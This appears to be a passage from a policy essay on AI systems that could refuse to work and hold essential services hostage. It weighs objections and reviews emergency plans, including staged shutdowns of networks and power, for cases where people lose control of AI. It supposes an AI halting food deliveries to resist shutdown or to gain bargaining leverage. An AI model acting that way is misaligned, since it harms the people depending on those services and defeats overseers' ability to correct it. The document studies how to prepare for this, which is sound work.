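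Another objection is that if an AI system refused to work, customers could switch to a rival. The objection is strong as long as rivals exist and work differently, but even the Pentagon needed 220 days to replace Claude. If Mohseni's assumptions hold, competition between AI systems would also matter less over time, since no competitor would offer people more than their cooperation was worth to it.

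Essential services have also handed only part of their work to AI. In the British survey of financial firms that Shelby cites, most uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but firms described only a small fraction as fully autonomous. That survey dates from November 2024 and covers only finance, so it is weak evidence about hospitals or power grids today. Even partial adoption can weaken a fallback. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to invest less in skills they think AI will soon replace.

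Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like theirs describe changes that reinforce one another but leave out the resistance that would slow the process, such as protests, political conflict and people changing their minds about AI. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through.

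Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that those who held back would lose to competitors. Both sides are making predictions about a society that doesn't yet exist. Still, resistance seems more likely to succeed while people can manage without the systems they want to refuse, which is a reason to prepare early even if Jedlička is right.

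Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, expect AI systems to stay subordinate because people set their goals. Mohseni replies that the bargain would then be with the people who control the AI. The coercer would again be a company or a government, and the measures would work roughly as they do in those cases.

### Emergency plans for losing control of AI

Governments and researchers have begun to plan for loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely hard or impossible. An AI system that people could switch off only by halting food deliveries might fit this definition. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

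*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at the think tank RAND, found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers set out how to escalate a problem and practise doing so regularly. A refusal by an AI system could be especially hard to classify, because at first it might look like an ordinary breakdown. Authorities could avoid some delay by releasing reserves whenever a service stops, before they know why.

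Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focus on where people use AI systems and what those systems are allowed to do. They want operators to check whether a failure could spread to other systems, give each AI system only the permissions it needs, and have emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Tight permissions limit the harm a system can do by acting, but they are less useful against a refusal, because a system that is only allowed to plan deliveries can still stop planning them.

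Gruetzemacher says more about fallbacks. He proposes different responses for a system that deliberately resists control and for an accident, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene:

| Severity | Deliberate resistance | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| Middle | Shutting down networks, denying access to computing | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separating national networks |
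| Highest | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

At the highest level, the government would itself have to cut off many of the services that an AI might have threatened to stop. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people, so he prioritizes food supplies, medicine supply chains and backup power. He argues that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable.

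The shutdown also has to last until engineers have dealt with the system that caused it, because otherwise the danger returns when the power comes back on. If that takes 60 days and the country has 30 days of cover, the shutdown costs €3 billion in the bargaining example. With 60 days of cover, the only cost would be the reserve itself, provided people could distribute the supplies without the networks and computers they had switched off.
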